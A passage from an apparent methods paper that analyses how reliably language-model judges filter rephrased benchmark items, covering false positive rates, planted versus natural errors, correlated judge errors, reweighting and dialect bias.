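These results bear on which passages to use in a test. Models have no background knowledge about the people in many CoQA passages, such as the story about the neighbour's soup, so a switched name tests whether the judge can follow the story. With famous people, though, a judge that has memorized who walked on the Moon first can reject "Buzz Aldrin" without using the passage, so its measured FPR will be too low. When it later filters rewrites, the same memorized fact could lead it to accept "Neil Armstrong" even if the rewrite has dropped the name.

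A judge that passes a test about unknown people may therefore fail one about famous people. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted only 4% of the altered CoQA answers in Truong and colleagues' test, but 77% of true SciQ answers that contradicted the swapped reference. The tasks and prompts differed too much for a fair comparison, so these results illustrate the argument but don't prove it.

The effect on the benchmark would differ too. If a rewrite omits a famous fact, the tested model, like the judge, may already know the answer and respond correctly. The judge's false positive then doesn't lower the model's score, but the question now tests memory instead of reading.

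An experiment could test this argument. The tester would first ask the judge each question without the passage and keep the questions it answers correctly. For each of these, the tester would make a second version of the passage and answer with invented names. In both versions, the tester would then remove or change the fact that supports the answer, leave the answer unchanged, and count how often the judge accepts it. If the argument is right, the FPR should be higher with the famous names than with the invented ones. When the answer is altered and the passage is left intact, the FPR should be no higher with the famous names, and perhaps lower.

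Testers would need about 140 items of each kind for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between rates of 5% and 15%, treating the two groups as independent. If the rates were close, testers could use stories about unknown people to choose judges for factual texts as well.

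## Planted errors compared with the errors rephrasing makes by itself

Altered answers test whether a judge catches planted errors. In use, the judge has to catch natural errors, the changes of meaning that a rewriting model makes without being asked. A judge could be good at catching planted errors but poor at catching natural ones. Three studies from autumn 2026 tested the same checking system on both kinds of error. The results look worse for natural errors in all three, although other differences could have affected each comparison.

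### Twenty planted faults and thirty disputed edits

Yang and Wang ran the most detailed checks, in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*. They asked GPT-6-Luna to rewrite single paragraphs of machine-learning papers to be more convincing, without changing any fact, number, attribution or hedge (a word such as "may" or "suggests" that weakens a claim). GPT-6.1-Sol then judged whether each rewrite kept the original's meaning.

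Sol rejected all 20 test items in which claims, hedges, attributions or aims had been deliberately changed while the numbers were kept intact. With so few items, this result is compatible with a true FPR of up to 16.8%.

They also had Claude Opus 5.5 recheck about a tenth of Sol's work without seeing Sol's verdicts. Sol had passed 1,002 of these 1,323 items, and Claude rejected 30 of the 1,002. One of the two researchers read all 30 and found 13 invalid and one uncertain. Five of the 13 changed a claim and three changed a claim's strength, although Sol had caught every planted error of these two kinds. Of the other five, four were incoherent and one deleted the wrong amount of text.

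These 13 misses are consistent with the perfect score. The published percentages imply that both models rejected about 174 of the 1,323 items and that Sol alone rejected about 147. If all of these were bad edits, and the 13 misses were Sol's only ones, its FPR would be 13 / (13 + 321), or about 4%. If only the 174 that both models rejected were bad, it would be 13 / (13 + 174), or 7%. A judge with a true rate of 7% has a 23% chance of rejecting all 20 planted faults, so the planted test was too small to rule out a rate of 7%.

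The estimates also leave out any bad edit that both models passed, because those edits never reached the human reader. Models do miss some of the same errors. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked whether labels were valid, and 26% of the invalid labels got past all of them. All 14 recognised 58% of the valid labels but only 2% of the invalid ones.

In a separate blind audit, the same researcher read 99 items that had passed all the automatic checks, mixed together and without the models' verdicts or scores:

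| Item | Invalid | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paper with several edits combined | 0 of 59 | 0–6.1% |
| Single paragraph edit | 0 of 20 | 0–16.8% |
| Removal of one experimental result | 6 of 20 | 11.9–54.3% |

In each removal, Luna had to delete the paragraphs that reported one result and keep the paper coherent. All six bad removals left damage, such as an empty heading or a count of experiments that no longer matched, and two also removed more than one result. The 20 planted faults included none like these, so Sol's perfect score on them didn't show whether Sol could catch such errors.

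The audit covered only items that had passed, so its percentages are the shares of passed items that were invalid, not FPRs. The zeros are also weak evidence that Sol missed nothing. If 1.3% of the passed edits were bad, as the 13 misses in 1,002 suggest, a random sample of 20 would contain no bad edits 77% of the time. Yang and Wang write that "no check estimates the miss rate for natural edits".

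### Reversals caught and small facts missed

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, studied what language models represent internally and needed edits that changed only one attribute of a text. For example, an edit might change a person's gender in a biography but not their occupation, the target attribute. Two models judged each edit. Klein kept it only if the intended attribute had changed and both judges found that the target attribute was the same, nothing else important had changed, and the text was no less fluent.

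Klein then took edits that had passed and planted one more error in each, using 50 edits for each kind of error in each dataset. The table shows the share that both judges still accepted.

| Planted error | Product reviews, negation edits | Product reviews, first-person edits | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion reversed | 6% | 8% | |
| Occupation changed | | | 0% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 16% | 18% | |
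| Gender cues mixed | | | 18% |
| Words garbled | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Minor fact changed | 70% | 88% | 52% |
| No error added | 86% | 92% | 94% |

The high rates for minor facts are partly deliberate, since Klein's rule allows small changes of meaning and some of the planted changes were trivial. An entailment judge needs to be stricter, because any fact may be the answer to a question, even a minor one like the number of passengers in the ferry story.

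For natural errors, Klein used restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food. Five other workers had labelled each review before and after editing. According to the majority, 89 of the 529 edits that Klein tested had failed to change the intended label. The two-judge rule rejected 84% of these failed edits (an FPR of 16%) and half of the successful ones (an FNR of 50%). Filtering reduced the share of failed edits from 17% to 6%.

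An FPR of 16% is about twice the rate for planted reversals. With these sample sizes, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The texts and one of the judges also differed, and an edit that fails to change an opinion is a different fault from a rewrite that loses a fact. The comparison therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that planted reversals were easier to catch.

Some natural errors in the product reviews also got through. Klein had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 read 100 of the accepted edits. They rated 12% to 22% of the negation edits as wrong, meaning that the edit had changed a fact, the opinion or its strength, or had broken the text. The rate was highest where the editing model had added a negation, as when it changed "one-of-a-kind" to "not ordinary". The two models' ratings agreed on only 73% of the edits, so these percentages are rough.

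### Why Qwen3-32B rejected harmless edits

One of Klein's judges was Qwen3-32B, which had made no errors on the altered CoQA answers. Here it was far too strict. Klein included harmless edits that only replaced neutral words with synonyms, and Qwen3-32B rejected about half of them:

| Texts | Rejected under the full rule | Found less fluent | Found to have changed the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 42% | 42% | 2% |
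| Restaurant reviews | 54% | 51% | 9% |
| Online comments | 56% | 53% | 12% |

The other judge, gpt-oss-120b, rejected only 3% to 8% of the same kinds of edit.

The acceptance rule probably explains most of the difference between Qwen3-32B's two results. In the CoQA test, the model read one text and decided whether it entailed an answer. Klein asked it to compare two texts, grade the fluency of each and look for other changes, and a single complaint was enough for rejection. If Klein had counted only whether the target attribute had changed, Qwen3-32B would have rejected 2% to 12% of the harmless edits. That is still above its rejection rate of zero on CoQA, where, as far as Truong and colleagues report, the correct answers had no harmless edits.

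This result is a reason not to add a question about style to an entailment judge's prompt, since persona rewrites are meant to sound different from polished English.

### Wrong answers from a database

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers that fail its checks. When they planted errors in correct answers, the checks that rely on a model's judgement withheld 70% to 90% of the altered answers. But the system's overall score withheld only 43.7% of the answers that were wrong to begin with. Venkat and Anjali conclude that testing with planted errors overstates how well such a system detects real ones.

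The true gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. The checks withheld between a third and two-fifths of the unchanged control answers, so some of their success on planted errors came from general strictness rather than from detecting the errors. The figures also compare individual checks with a combined score.

Their account suggests why natural errors are harder to catch. When the model makes a mistake, it has usually picked the wrong column or definition and then calculated correctly. It rarely invents a number. In one illustrative example, a query counts the sites in a state using a column that staff stopped filling in years ago, and returns 2 when the true number is 213. Because the column exists and the arithmetic is right, a checker that can see only the database has little basis for flagging the answer.

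None of the three studies shows whether planted errors rank judges correctly. That would require separate error rates for several judges on both planted errors and errors from rephrasing, but Klein reports the results on failed edits only for the two judges combined. A test with planted errors might understate every judge's FPR and still identify the best judge.

Until someone runs that comparison, a bad result on altered answers is more informative than a good one. If a judge accepts "34" when the passage gives 43, it will probably also accept a rephrasing that makes the same mistake. But rejecting "34" doesn't show that it would also reject a rephrasing that changes "43" to "dozens".

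### Why high agreement says little about the FPR

Researchers who check a filter against people often report only agreement, the share of items on which the judge and a person reach the same verdict. If a share *b* of the rephrasings are bad, and the human verdicts are correct,

agreement = 1 − *b* × FPR − (1 − *b*) × FNR

When *b* is small, the FPR hardly affects the total. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 rephrasings have lost the answer:

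| | Judge that accepts everything | Judge that reads carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rephrasings accepted | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Good rephrasings rejected | 0 of 970 | 40 of 970 |
| FPR | 100% | 10% |
| FNR | 0% | 4.1% |
| Agreement | 97.0% | 95.7% |

The useless judge has the higher agreement. It would keep all 30 unanswerable items, and the careful judge would keep three.

Real judges can come close to this. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) used BLiMP, a grammar benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence should sound acceptable and the other should not. About 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs. For 19 pairs (5.5%), at most half of the people chose the sentence BLiMP labels acceptable.

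Tang and Qu asked three models to choose the better sentence in each pair. The models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people. But the models caught only 9% to 20% of the doubtful labels, an FPR of 80% to 91%. A single person agreed with the majority less often, on 87% of pairs, but caught 47% of the doubtful labels.

Nineteen pairs is a small sample, and some of the disagreement may reflect dialect rather than mistakes. The models did better on a Quebec French benchmark with 112 doubtful labels, where they caught 38% to 46% and one person caught 50%. When Tang and Qu had the models rate each sentence separately, the models caught more of the doubtful labels in both languages but also flagged more good pairs.

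The good pairs that the models flagged tended to be harder ones. Tang and Qu's main filter used ratings by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Among pairs whose labels people supported, ten open language models scored 18.9 points lower on those that Gemini flagged than on those it accepted. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the ten models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random. A test on altered answers measures only false positives, so it can't reveal this bias. Testing on harmless edits may not reveal it either if they are all easy to read.

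### Three human checks of filters

In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini reword benchmark questions. They kept a new wording only if two other models judged it equivalent to the original and a small entailment model classified each version as entailing the other. Five people then checked 1,072 pairs and agreed with the pipeline on 96.9% to 98.0% of them, depending on the benchmark.

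Faghih and colleagues describe this as a check of the wordings they had kept. If so, every disagreement is a bad wording that the filter accepted, and the invalid share is about 2.5%. That low share is good for the benchmark, but it is weak evidence about the filter because it also depends on how many wordings were bad before filtering. If 5% were bad, and the filter never rejected a good one, an invalid share of 2.5% would mean an FPR of about 49%. If 20% were bad, the same share would mean an FPR of about 10%.

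For *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues checked four kinds of edit that were likely to damage a question: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 2,400 examples and found only five that had lost crucial information, for instance because an edit had broken up the phrase "greater than". Three people labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases.

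These two figures are hard to reconcile with a low FPR. GPT-5 flagged only 0.2% of the 2,400 examples. If it flagged equally few in the sample that people labelled, nearly all of the 6% disagreement must come from examples that people marked as losing information and GPT-5 didn't. Its FPR would then be close to 100%. Romanou and colleagues don't publish the counts needed to check this. The human labels could also be wrong, since the annotators agreed with one another only 89% of the time.

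They checked paraphrases separately and had the opposite problem, too few bad examples. About 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, so they mixed in some deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to give annotators a reason to use the lower end of the scale.

The check in *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) is the most informative of the three because people read rejected items as well as accepted ones. Cho and Lee were building a benchmark for search systems. GPT-5 Nano extracted facts from documents and filtered them, and later filtered questions that GPT-5 had written from those facts. Eight researchers judged 480 items, half of which had passed the filters. Cho and Lee treat "fail" as the positive result, so the table converts their counts.

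| Filter | FPR | FNR | Invalid share of kept items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 8 of 77 (10%) | 51 of 163 (31%) | 8 of 120 (7%) | 75% |
| Questions | 12 of 73 (16%) | 59 of 167 (35%) | 12 of 120 (10%) | 70% |

The agreement is much lower than in the other two checks, but the false positive rate is far below that of Tang and Qu's models, which agreed with people about 95% of the time. Cho and Lee's filters mostly erred by rejecting good items, which Cho and Lee say they preferred to keeping flawed ones.

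They also report that only 4.2% of all items (20 of 480) passed when they should have failed. Of the 150 items that people judged bad, 13% passed.

The rates in the table also need correcting because Cho and Lee sampled equal numbers of passes and fails, while in the full data about 57% of the facts from the same three subject areas passed. Weighting the sample to match that pass rate raises the FPR for facts from 10% to about 13% and lowers the FNR from 31% to about 26%. The invalid share doesn't change because it concerns only the items that passed.

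### What each design can measure

Altered answers save time because every one is an error. Showing an FPR below 5% takes 72 errors, which a tester can write in an afternoon. If 3% of rephrasings are bad, finding 72 natural errors requires reading about 2,400 rephrasings, which takes 20 hours at 30 seconds each.

| Design | Faults it covers | Correct verdict | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
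| Altered answers | Those the tester chose | Certain, if somebody checks each item | FPR for those faults |
| Reading accepted rephrasings | Natural ones that got through | The reader's judgement | Invalid share |
| Reading accepted and rejected rephrasings | Natural ones, caught or missed | The reader's judgement | FPR, FNR and invalid share, after weighting |
| Reading rephrasings that two judges dispute | Natural ones that only one judge caught | The reader's judgement | A minimum number of misses |

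Reading disputed items finds errors quickly. Yang and Wang's reader found 13 in 30, when 30 randomly chosen items that the judge had passed would probably have contained none. Reading rejected items is also efficient, but it finds only errors that the judge caught. The errors the judge missed, which determine how bad the finished benchmark is, are scattered among the accepted items, where they are hardest to find.

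### Faults that altered answers do not imitate

In these studies, rephrasing seldom introduced errors like "34" for "43". In Yang and Wang's pilot, whole-paper rewrites failed because they changed hedges, altered qualifications about what was new, or confused what the researchers intended with what they achieved. Some of the edits Klein's readers examined broadened a claim, such as one that cut "I have" from "the worst movie I have ever seen". The persona rewrite that replaced Shanghai with China made a fact vaguer.

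The table shows how such faults might look in the ferry story. For the lost hedge and the changed aim, the original wording in the second column is hypothetical.

| Natural fault | Original | Rephrasing | Question it spoils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "in a single night" | Phrase missing | How long did the crossings take? |
| Vaguer wording | "with a fever" | "feeling poorly" | What was wrong with Owen? |
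| Lost hedge | "ice may have broken the bridge" | "ice broke the bridge" | Is the cause of the collapse certain? |
| Aim turned into achievement | "set out to take 43 people" | "took 43 people" | How many people did she plan to take? |
| Unclear reference | "Ruth Calder ran the ferry" | "Calder ran the ferry" | Who ran the ferry? |

Most of these faults, like the missing "43" in the bad rephrasing, don't make the text contradict the benchmark's answer. "Feeling poorly" is compatible with a fever, and "Calder" could refer to Ruth.

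A tester can also plant these faults by editing the text and leaving the answer alone. If the tester deletes "in a single night" from the ferry passage, the correct verdict on "one night" becomes 0, provided no other sentence supplies the fact. The most realistic items would come from the rewriting model itself. When a reader finds a rephrasing that has lost an answer, the tester can add it to a permanent test set and use it on every later judge. Such a set would still over-represent errors that people or judges notice easily, unless some of its items came from reading a random sample of accepted rephrasings.

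## Two judges and the effect of their disagreements on the result

Truong and colleagues used each of two models in their pipeline, Gemma-3-27b and Qwen3-32b, to rewrite texts and to judge them. The judges gave the same verdict on about 85% of items across the three benchmarks. The other 15%, which one judge accepted and the other rejected, make up the disagreement region.

Truong and colleagues call this strong alignment, but an agreement rate means little without the judges' acceptance rates. Two judges that each accepted 90% of items at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If each accepted half, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 85% would be impressive. Truong and colleagues don't report either judge's acceptance rate. Some of the disagreement may also be random, given the temperature of 0.7.

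### How disputed items became error bars

To test whether the choice of judge affected their results, the researchers first scored each persona on the items where the judges agreed, presumably those that both accepted. They then added a random 25% of the disputed items and scored the persona again, and did the same with 50%, 75% and 100%. They repeated this ten times, reshuffling the disputed items each time. The 100% score is the same in every repeat because it always includes all the disputed items. Each persona's error bar runs from its lowest score to its highest, so it shows how far the score moves when disputed items are added and is not a confidence interval.

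The appendix is unclear on this point, but the bars seem to extend about 4 percentage points towards worse performance and about 2 towards better. Adding disputed items made the results worse in about 88% of cases. The worst-performing personas mostly stayed the same. The average gap between the best and worst quarters of personas was 20 points on CoQA, 11 on CosmosQA and 28 on DS-1000, so a shift of 4 points would not remove it on any benchmark.

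A shift of 4 points is still large for so few items. Suppose both judges accepted 75% of the rephrasings, both rejected 10%, and they disagreed on 15%. If the disputed items were added to the accepted ones, they would make up a sixth of the set. To lower the average by 4 points, they would have to score 24 points below the rest, about the gap between the best and worst personas. The disputed items must then be either unusually hard to read or often missing the answer.

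### Why the weaker judge on the test accepted fewer items

Truong and colleagues show Gemma's results in their main figures because Gemma was "more conservative in accepting entailment". That is odd, because Gemma had accepted ten of the 77 altered answers and Qwen had accepted none.

If *b* is the share of rephrasings that are bad, a judge's acceptance rate is

acceptance rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − FNR) + *b* × FPR

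The first term counts the good rephrasings it accepts and the second counts the bad ones. On the altered answers, both judges had an FNR of zero. If those rates held for rephrasings, Qwen would accept a share 1 − *b* and Gemma would accept 1 − *b* + 0.13*b*, which is more. In fact Gemma accepted less, so at least one of the measured rates did not carry over. Writing that Gemma's acceptance rate is below Qwen's, and rearranging, gives

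*b* × (FPR of Gemma − FPR of Qwen) < (1 − *b*) × (FNR of Gemma − FNR of Qwen)

If Gemma still had the higher FPR on rephrasings, the left side is positive, so Gemma's FNR must be higher than Qwen's and can't be zero. This conclusion fails only if Gemma had the lower FPR there, in which case the test ranked the two judges in the wrong order.

The first explanation seems more likely because it requires only a small difference in FNR. If 10% of the rephrasings were bad, and Gemma's FPR were still 13% and Qwen's still zero, an FNR 1.5 points higher than Qwen's would make Gemma the stricter judge. The test would not have revealed such a gap if it used only the original passages, as seems likely.

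The 15% disagreement also shows that the rates measured in the test did not hold for the rephrasings. At those rates, the judges would agree on every good rephrasing and differ on 13% of the bad ones, so they could not disagree on 15% of items even if every rephrasing were bad. At the top of Gemma's confidence interval, 22.6%, about two-thirds of the rephrasings would have to be bad to produce that much disagreement. One judge or the other is wrong about each disputed item, so their overall error rates on rephrasings must add up to at least 15%. Agreement may have been higher on CoQA alone, since it's unclear how a judge should treat DS-1000's code, but the paper gives only the combined figure.

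If the FNR explanation is right, "conservative" describes only how many items Gemma kept, not their quality. Gemma would have rejected more good rephrasings than Qwen and also accepted more bad ones. Restricting the main analysis to items that both judges accepted would have been stricter than relying on either judge alone.

### When strict filtering gives a lower bound

Truong and colleagues claim that strict filtering makes the measured drops a lower bound, and they think the error bars support this. Adding disputed items mostly lowers the scores, and their main estimates lie near the top of the bars.

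The claim depends on how two opposite effects compare. Let *v* be the invalid share of the kept items. Then

measured drop = (1 − *v*) × *D*(accepted) + *v* × *D*(unanswerable)

true drop = (1 − FNR) × *D*(accepted) + FNR × *D*(rejected)

where *D*(accepted) and *D*(rejected) are the average drops on good rephrasings that the judge accepts and rejects, and *D*(unanswerable) is the average drop on bad ones that it accepts. The measured drop is a lower bound only if

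*v* × [*D*(unanswerable) − *D*(accepted)] ≤ FNR × [*D*(rejected) − *D*(accepted)]

The left side is what false positives add to the measured drop, and the right side is what false negatives hide.

Suppose models lose 5 points on accepted good rephrasings, 10 points on rejected good ones and 60 points when the answer is missing, and the judge's FNR is 10%. The right side is then half a point, so the invalid share can be at most 0.9%. If 10% of the rephrasings were bad before filtering, the judge's FPR could be at most about 7%. On the altered answers, Qwen's FPR of zero meets that limit, but Gemma's 13% doesn't. If models instead lost 20 points on the rejected good rephrasings, an FPR of up to 23% would be low enough. So the claim may well be true, but a low FPR alone doesn't establish it.

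### What the disputed items cannot show

The error bars can't settle the matter, because disputed items would score badly under either explanation. These two invented cases give the same result:

| | Hard style | Missing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on items both judges accept | 75% | 75% |
| Disputed items that lack the answer | 0% | 30% |
| Accuracy on disputed items that have the answer | 60% | 75% |
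| Accuracy on disputed items that lack it | none to score | 25% |
| Accuracy on all disputed items | 60% | 60% |

In the first case, leaving out the disputed items hides a real effect of style, as Truong and colleagues suppose. In the second case, style has no extra effect on the disputed items, and including them creates a spurious drop in scores. The scores would drop by the same amount in both cases. The disputed items are probably a mixture of the two, since 13 of the 30 disputed edits that Yang and Wang checked were invalid.

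*Same Question, Different Answers* reports a similar check with the same ambiguity. The researchers first used GPT-4.1-mini to approve paraphrases of school maths problems, then required GPT-5 to approve them too. They measured how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its result on most of the paraphrases. With the second judge, this mismatch rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. The researchers conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is. That is fair for the overall pattern, since weaker models remained far less consistent, but between a third and a half of the measured inconsistency disappeared for the strong models. This could be because GPT-5 removed faulty paraphrases or because it removed hard ones.

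Reading the disputed items would distinguish between the two explanations. Truong and colleagues' manual review of 60 extreme examples per benchmark can't, because they did it before bringing in the judges and don't report how many of the examples had lost the answer. The sample was also tiny, since each rewriting model could produce up to 600,000 versions of the CoQA passages (500 passages for each of 1,200 personas). Someone who checked 100 random disputed items could estimate the share without an answer to within about 10 percentage points.

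Researchers could also have a model turn the disputed texts back into standard English without seeing the originals. The tested models' scores should recover if style was the problem and stay low if the answer was missing, unless the converting model happened to guess it.

### What the reweighting corrects

To restore the benchmark's original mix of easy and hard questions after filtering, Truong and colleagues averaged the ten tested models' scores on each original item and used a clustering algorithm to sort the items into ten groups by difficulty. They then weighted each group by its share of the original benchmark:

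corrected score = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × (average score on surviving items in group *k*)

Here *n*ₖ is the number of original items in group *k*, and *n* is the total. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a score of 80%, and half are hard, with a score of 40%, so the correct average is 60%. If the judge keeps 90% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, the kept items average 64%. Reweighting brings this back to 60%.

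This correction accounts for how hard the question is but not how hard the rewrite is, because it groups questions by scores on the original wording. Suppose models score 50% on hard questions in a plain style and 30% on the same questions in a rambling style, and both styles are equally common. If the judge discards every rambling version, the hard group's score rises from 40% to 50%, and the corrected average is 65% instead of 60%.

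The second correction could make this worse. When averaging across personas, Truong and colleagues weighted each persona by the number of its items that passed the filter. If one persona keeps 95 of 100 items and scores 70%, and another keeps 60 and scores 50%, their plain average is 60% but their weighted average is 62.3%. If the judge rejected the second persona's items because of its style, the weighting would make that style count for even less. Both problems would make the measured drop too small, which is consistent with a lower bound but would hide part of the effect the researchers set out to measure.

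### Do judges reject some writing styles more often?

Truong and colleagues compared the style of the rephrasings that passed with that of those that failed. Vocabulary was about equally varied in both groups. They differed mainly in length, in the use of colons and semicolons, and, for the worst-performing personas, in the amount of hedging. The difference in hedging could reflect a real loss of meaning, because "I think it was maybe forty-three" doesn't quite entail "43". It could also reflect a bias in the judge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that words expressing certainty or doubt affected the verdicts of all five judges it tested, though stronger judges were less sensitive.

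The closest evidence on dialect comes from a paraphrase filter that didn't use a language model as its judge. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 rewrite short texts in five ways, then compared the automatic filter's decisions with human ones. The table converts their results to the rates used here.

| Kind of rewrite | FNR | Invalid share of kept rewrites |
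|---|---|---|
| Prepositions changed | 9% | 11% |
| Synonyms | 9% | 33% |
| Formal style | 10% | 7% |
| African American English | 24% | 17% |
| Active and passive voice exchanged | 28% | 57% |

The filter wrongly rejected valid rewrites in African American English more than twice as often as valid formal ones, and it also let through a larger share of bad ones. Dialect wasn't the worst case, though. The filter was likely to have trouble with dialect because one of its checks measured how predictable the wording was to a language model, which puts non-standard grammar at a disadvantage. The human labels are also less certain for dialect, since none of the three annotators was an expert in it. To count as valid, a rewrite had to preserve the meaning, follow the instructions and sound natural.

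Language models that grade answers can be biased against informal and non-native English even when told to ignore style. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions and made three versions of each, with grammar errors, slang or non-native phrasing. On essays, Llama 3.3 70B took off 1.90 points out of 10 for informal language and 1.35 for non-native phrasing, and Qwen 2.5 72B took off 1.20 and 0.90. In mathematics and programming, the penalties were mostly close to zero. An entailment judge also decides a definite question, as in those subjects, so its bias may be closer to these small penalties. Misspellings alone may matter even less. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), an automated scoring system gave almost the same average scores until about 30% of the characters were wrong.

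Results can also depend on who produced the dialect text. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. When software converted the texts into African American Language, the models' accuracy fell by 4 points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored the converted texts lower than the originals. But when people had written both versions, 11 of the 17 scored the African American Language version higher on average, nine of them significantly. Persona rewrites are also machine-made, so a judge's verdicts on them may be a poor guide to how it would treat a real speaker's text.

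A judge might also reject good rewrites because it misunderstands them. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) examined questions that models had answered correctly in standard English. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points when the questions were in Singaporean or African American English. In *EnDive* (2025), which covers five dialects, GPT-4o-mini lost 2 to 3 points on BoolQ but 12 to 14 on FOLIO, where a model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements. FOLIO is closer to entailment judging than BoolQ is, so the larger drop is worrying for filters. Accuracy doesn't show which kind of error increased, though, and mistakes in converting the statements into dialect may explain part of the drop.

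A researcher would need to know an entailment judge's FNR for each writing style, which none of these experiments measures. To measure it, people would have to read rephrasings in each style, keep those that still entail the answer, and count how many of those the judge rejects. About 120 valid rephrasings per style would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between formal and African American English in the table.

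Gemma is both a judge and one of the ten tested models. If it can't find the answer in a rambling text, it may reject the text, which removes a question it would have got wrong. Its score could then fall less than those of the other nine models. Any such advantage was limited, because Gemma still did badly with 12 of the 14 personas that caused trouble for most models on all three benchmarks.

### Errors that both judges make

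A second judge reveals an error only if it doesn't make the same one. When both judges accept a rephrasing that has lost its answer, the item joins the agreed set, and Truong and colleagues' procedure includes it at every step. Suppose both judges accept 750 of 1,000 rephrasings. Their overall agreement could be 85% whether all 750 kept their answers or 60 had lost them, and the error bars would not account for those 60. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang report that two models agreed on 86.6% of verdicts and call this agreement "a measure of consistency rather than correctness".

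*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes on a task close to entailment judging. Nine models, including Qwen3-32B, decided whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. All nine gave the same label on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that divided people, so the error rates would be lower for plain facts such as the number of ferry passengers. The errors were still correlated on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

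The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. If two judges have false-positive rates FPR₁ and FPR₂, and the correlation between their errors on bad items is *φ*, the chance that both accept a bad item is

FPR₁ × FPR₂ + *φ* × √[FPR₁(1 − FPR₁) × FPR₂(1 − FPR₂)]

Two judges that each have an FPR of 10% would both accept 1% of bad items if their errors were independent, and 4.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.39. With that correlation, the second judge would catch only 55% of the bad items that the first accepts, instead of 90%.

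Choosing judges from different companies, as Truong and colleagues did, may not help much. In Kohli's data, the average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a bigger difference for models with the same developer or architecture, but it also reports that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. Better judges might therefore miss fewer bad items but have more of their remaining misses in common.

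The evidence is mixed on whether a different kind of judge makes more independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which specialise in returning a verdict with a confidence score. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. But *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports very different errors on a task with 266 items in Indian English. A decision model called Jev was right on 106 items that the best language model got wrong, and the language model was right on 40 that Jev got wrong. The researchers had expected Jev's confidence scores to be less reliable on dialect, but the scores were the most reliable of any of the 22 models.

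The judges' verdicts alone cannot reveal the errors they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that consistent shared errors leave no contradiction to detect, so upper bounds based on agreement fail. Altered answers can help because a tester can count how many both judges accept. Qwen rejected all 77, so the judges shared no errors on those items, although they could still both accept up to 4.7% of such answers.

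For natural errors, someone has to read rephrasings that both judges accepted. In the example above, the lower-bound claim required an invalid share of at most 0.9%. To show this with 95% confidence, a reader would have to check about 330 randomly chosen rephrasings and find none invalid, which would take just under three hours at 30 seconds each.

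## Choosing a judge from its error rates

Dividing the bad rephrasings that a judge accepts by everything it accepts gives the invalid share. If *b* is again the share of rephrasings that are bad before filtering, then

invalid share = *b* × FPR / [*b* × FPR + (1 − *b*)(1 − FNR)]

and the share of good items kept is simply 1 − FNR. The table uses three of the FPRs measured on the altered CoQA answers and assumes no false negatives:

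| FPR | Invalid share if 10% of rephrasings are bad | Invalid share if 30% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (Qwen3-8b) | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 13% (Gemma-3-27b) | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| 35% (Gemma-3-1b) | 3.7% | 13.0% |

The rewriting model can matter more than the judge. In Bentham and Srikumar's check, one rewriter changed the meaning of 4% of questions and another changed 38%. If those are the shares of bad rephrasings, a judge with an FPR of 13% would leave an invalid share of 0.5% with the first rewriter and 7.4% with the second. Keeping the second rewriter but switching to a judge with an FPR of 3% would still leave an invalid share of 1.8%.

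The same formula is easier to use as odds:

invalid items / valid items = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [FPR / (1 − FNR)]

A judge therefore affects the invalid share only through the ratio FPR / (1 − FNR). A judge with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 50% leaves the same invalid share as one with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 0%, but it discards half of the valid rephrasings.

Researchers can also start from the largest invalid share they will tolerate, *t*, and work back to the highest acceptable FPR:

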